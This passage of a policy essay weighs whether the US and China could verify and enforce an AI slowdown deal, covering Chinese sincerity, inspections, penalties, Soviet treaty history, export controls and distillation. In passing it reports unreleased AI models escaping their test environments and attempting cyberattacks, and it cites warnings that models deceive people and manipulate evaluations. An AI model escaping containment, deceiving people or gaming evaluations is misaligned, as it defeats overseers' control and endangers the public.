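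1. An AI that nobody controls would endanger the Communist Party along with everyone else.
2. Chinese leaders understand this.
3. A government that fears the result of breaking a limit has reason to keep the limit even when nobody is watching.
4. So Beijing could be a sincere partner in an AI slowdown agreement.

The quotations are relevant to the second premise. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, compared reckless AI competition to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

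An insincere government can easily make such speeches. Soviet diplomats helped write the bioweapons ban while their government was deciding to expand its program. The statements in the memo call for rules, monitoring and international bodies, but none offers to cap training or admit foreign inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg point out that a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. Suppose a sincere government would make speeches like these 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that Beijing was sincere should then raise that estimate only to 53 percent.

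Beijing has sometimes dismissed fears about AI. When Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September, Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Their suspicion is understandable, since Amodei had also said that China must not become the dominant AI power.

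China's actions at home are better evidence. It has had a national AI safety body since June 2025, and one of the body's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a count by the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. According to the column, Chinese officials used to worry mainly about what AI systems might say and now worry more about what the systems might do.

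A government that wanted only to slow its rivals would have little reason to encourage AI safety research. But encouraging that research does not show that a government would stop a promising AI project. The Soviet Union ran a real biodefense program and used it to hide its biological weapons program.

China's efforts to build international institutions can also be read in two ways. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on July 16, with headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg had described the plan for the organization as a way for Beijing to set the rules. It could be both that and a sincere response to danger, since governments usually prefer safety rules they have written themselves.

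The two countries' shared interest is clearest in preventing misuse by third parties. The Tsinghua paper says that neither country gains if small groups can use AI to make biological weapons. McGuire, who expects good faith from Beijing on little else, agrees. An agreement not to release models with such abilities would also be fairly easy to check, because a release is public. It would not limit what either government or its companies did with unreleased models.

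### A deal without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman starts from the same shared fear but does not rely on Beijing's sincerity:

1. Neither government benefits from losing control of AI that can copy itself, build its own successors or evade oversight.
2. Neither will slow down alone, because the other might continue in secret.
3. They can agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of work must slow or stop when the signs appear.
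4. If cheating is likely enough to come out, and costs enough when it does, each will comply without trusting the other.

Possible warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing. Wagman prefers such triggers to a permanent speed limit, which would be harder to negotiate.

Most of these signs would appear inside a laboratory. Outsiders might notice a jump in computing, but only the developer would see how much of its research was being done by AI, and a government that wanted to continue would not report it. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman accepts this as part of the answer but concedes that it does not let Washington see what Beijing is doing. Triggers therefore change what the parties promise more than they make compliance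 easier to check.

In a May article, Wagman (2026), who used to chair a group at the Financial Action Task Force, urged governments to draw on people with experience of coordination between parties that distrust each other. The task force sets international standards against money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of those countries. It is a useful model for judging how well a state supervises private companies, but a weaker one for catching a state that has ordered the forbidden work, since the Soviet Union's laws and paperwork would have looked good to reviewers.

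The penalty for cheating is as important as the chance of detection. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States must therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement that binds both countries. The same threat could later deter cheating, since a country that had signed to protect its trade would risk losing it.

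Beijing has reason to doubt such threats. In 2025 the United States and China escalated their trade restrictions and then negotiated to remove them, partly because China had cut exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then avoided responding to Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce. Britain and the United States were similarly gentle with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990.

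In the earlier model, a punishment that other governments impose only one time in five deters no better than a punishment one-fifth as large that is always imposed. If the gain from cheating equals the full punishment, inspectors would have to catch 83 percent of breaches to deter cheating, instead of 50 percent.

Governments could narrow that gap by writing penalties into the agreement that take effect when inspectors find a violation, without a new political decision. They might also be more willing to punish violations of an AI agreement than espionage, which both countries practice and expect. But if a penalty would damage both economies, the injured country would still be tempted to ignore the violation, and false alarms would make automatic penalties dangerous.

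### What the Soviet case can show

Dodge and Hochberg treat the Soviet Union's violation of the bioweapons ban as proof that governments without the rule of law cheat, while R Street treats it as proof that bans fail when nobody can check compliance. This case alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the Soviet Union was an autocracy and the ban also had no inspections.

A better test is to compare how the same government behaved under different rules. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's sites.

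| | Bioweapons ban, without inspections | Missile treaty of 1987, with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Ran the largest secret program on record | Destroyed its missiles while inspectors watched |
| United States | No known large program; disputed tests of a copied bomblet | Destroyed its missiles while inspectors watched |

Between 1988 and 1991, Gorbachev's government complied with a missile treaty that allowed inspections while violating a germ weapons treaty that did not. The government was autocratic in both cases, so autocracy alone cannot explain the violation. Inspections made much less difference to the United States, which gave up germ weapons without them. This suggests that checks matter most for a government that can silence its own people. It also fits that American officials date Russia's first banned missile tests to the late 2000s, after missile inspections ended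 in 2001.

The treaties differed in more than inspections. Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty and had negotiated it himself, but he inherited the germ program. Missiles are also easier to count than germs. Some autocracies, including Iraq and North Korea, have cheated under inspection.

The claim that unverified bans fail is also too broad, since most parties to the bioweapons ban seem to have kept it. Many never wanted the weapons, and the United States no longer wanted them by 1969, so R Street exaggerates when it presents the ban as a constraint that deprived the honest parties of an advantage. R Street also dates the Soviet program from just after the signing, but the decision to expand it came a few months earlier. R Street's warning still applies to AI, perhaps more strongly, because a country that paused AI development would be giving up something it badly wanted.

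R Street also claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Chips are a fairly close equivalent for large training runs, but not for research ideas.

Some Chinese officials and officers draw a third lesson from Soviet history. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the Chinese military think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. In the Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a Chinese counterpart how Washington and Moscow had slowly built up nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

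This claim is historically doubtful, because the Soviet Union had much larger problems than arms control, including a failing economy. But if Chinese leaders believe it, they would have a reason to refuse any serious limit, or to sign one without meaning to keep it. Refusal would be more consistent with China's record, since it at first stayed out of the bioweapons ban.

### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

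Chinese officials have good reasons for suspicion too. According to China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based journal, China widely sees the American-led approach to AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Much of this perception comes from the export controls on advanced chips. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) describes how Washington let Nvidia and AMD sell some of these chips to China again in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, then approved a more capable chip that December. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington tightened the rules again, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

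When a government sells exemptions from a security rule, it is harder to believe that the rule is about security. American officials also say openly that they want to stay ahead. Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. McGuire would combine safety talks with "maximum pressure" to widen the lead. A Chinese official who read his article could reasonably conclude that a limit on computing would be another export control, but one that China had agreed to.

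This suspicion affects the agenda. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted after the May summit that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks, and the analysts expected export controls to come up. McGuire wants to exclude that subject. R Street also objects to the Treasury's role, because finance officials may agree to technical limits they do not understand. China may want relief from chip controls in exchange for accepting any limit, but many Americans regard those controls as their main protection if China cheats.

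The second reason is that the United States has a record of leaving agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran. A Chinese leader who closed a major AI project under a deal with Trump would have to consider what the next president might do. Trump rejected guardrails in September, then endorsed minimal ones in November on the same day that he promised to block strong regulation. R Street's naval example therefore counts against the United States, which in recent decades has most often failed to keep agreements by openly leaving them.

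The third reason is that American companies keep much of their work internal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Salib and Goldstein mention incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. If a deal limited only what companies released, American companies could keep using stronger systems to build their successors, and Beijing would see nothing change. Wagman acknowledges that China would have every reason to defect if it believed American laboratories were secretly advancing.

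China can read about American companies' internal models in the American press. In September it could also follow the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. This gives China an advantage, because American officials have no comparable view of Chinese laboratories. But American disclosures of this kind are irregular, and a classified government project would produce fewer of them than a company does.

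The two governments therefore need different protections. Inspectors could reassure Washington about secret breaches but would not stop an American president from leaving the agreement. Beijing would gain more from a long notice period, approval by Congress, or benefits received before it closed anything.

### The dispute over distillation

Americans who distrust China often mention *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Dodge and Hochberg say the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models, and McGuire classes both "distillation attacks" and chip smuggling as theft.

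On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

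The Chinese answer is partly right. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors, so calling the technique standard does not answer the complaint that companies broke their contracts.

The distillation accusations are weak evidence about how China would treat an agreement it had signed. They concern companies breaking another company's terms of service, and Beijing had not promised to prevent distillation. A pledge from 2015 is a closer test. Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Such hacking by China seemed to decline for a time, but by 2018 American officials were saying China was violating the pledge.

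The distillation dispute is some evidence of Beijing's priorities. Beijing can stop a company within days when it wants to, but it has defended distillation. That is rational for a government that is behind in AI and has made no promise, but other countries could not assume that it would restrain profitable firms out of goodwill. An agreement would have to name distillation explicitly to forbid it.

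Distillation matters more for the design of a limit, because training a model to imitate a strong one usually takes less computing than developing an equally strong model from scratch. If a treaty capped training compute and American companies kept selling access to their best models, Chinese developers could close much of the gap while obeying the cap. American companies can detect some distillation without China's permission, because the queries pass through their own servers.
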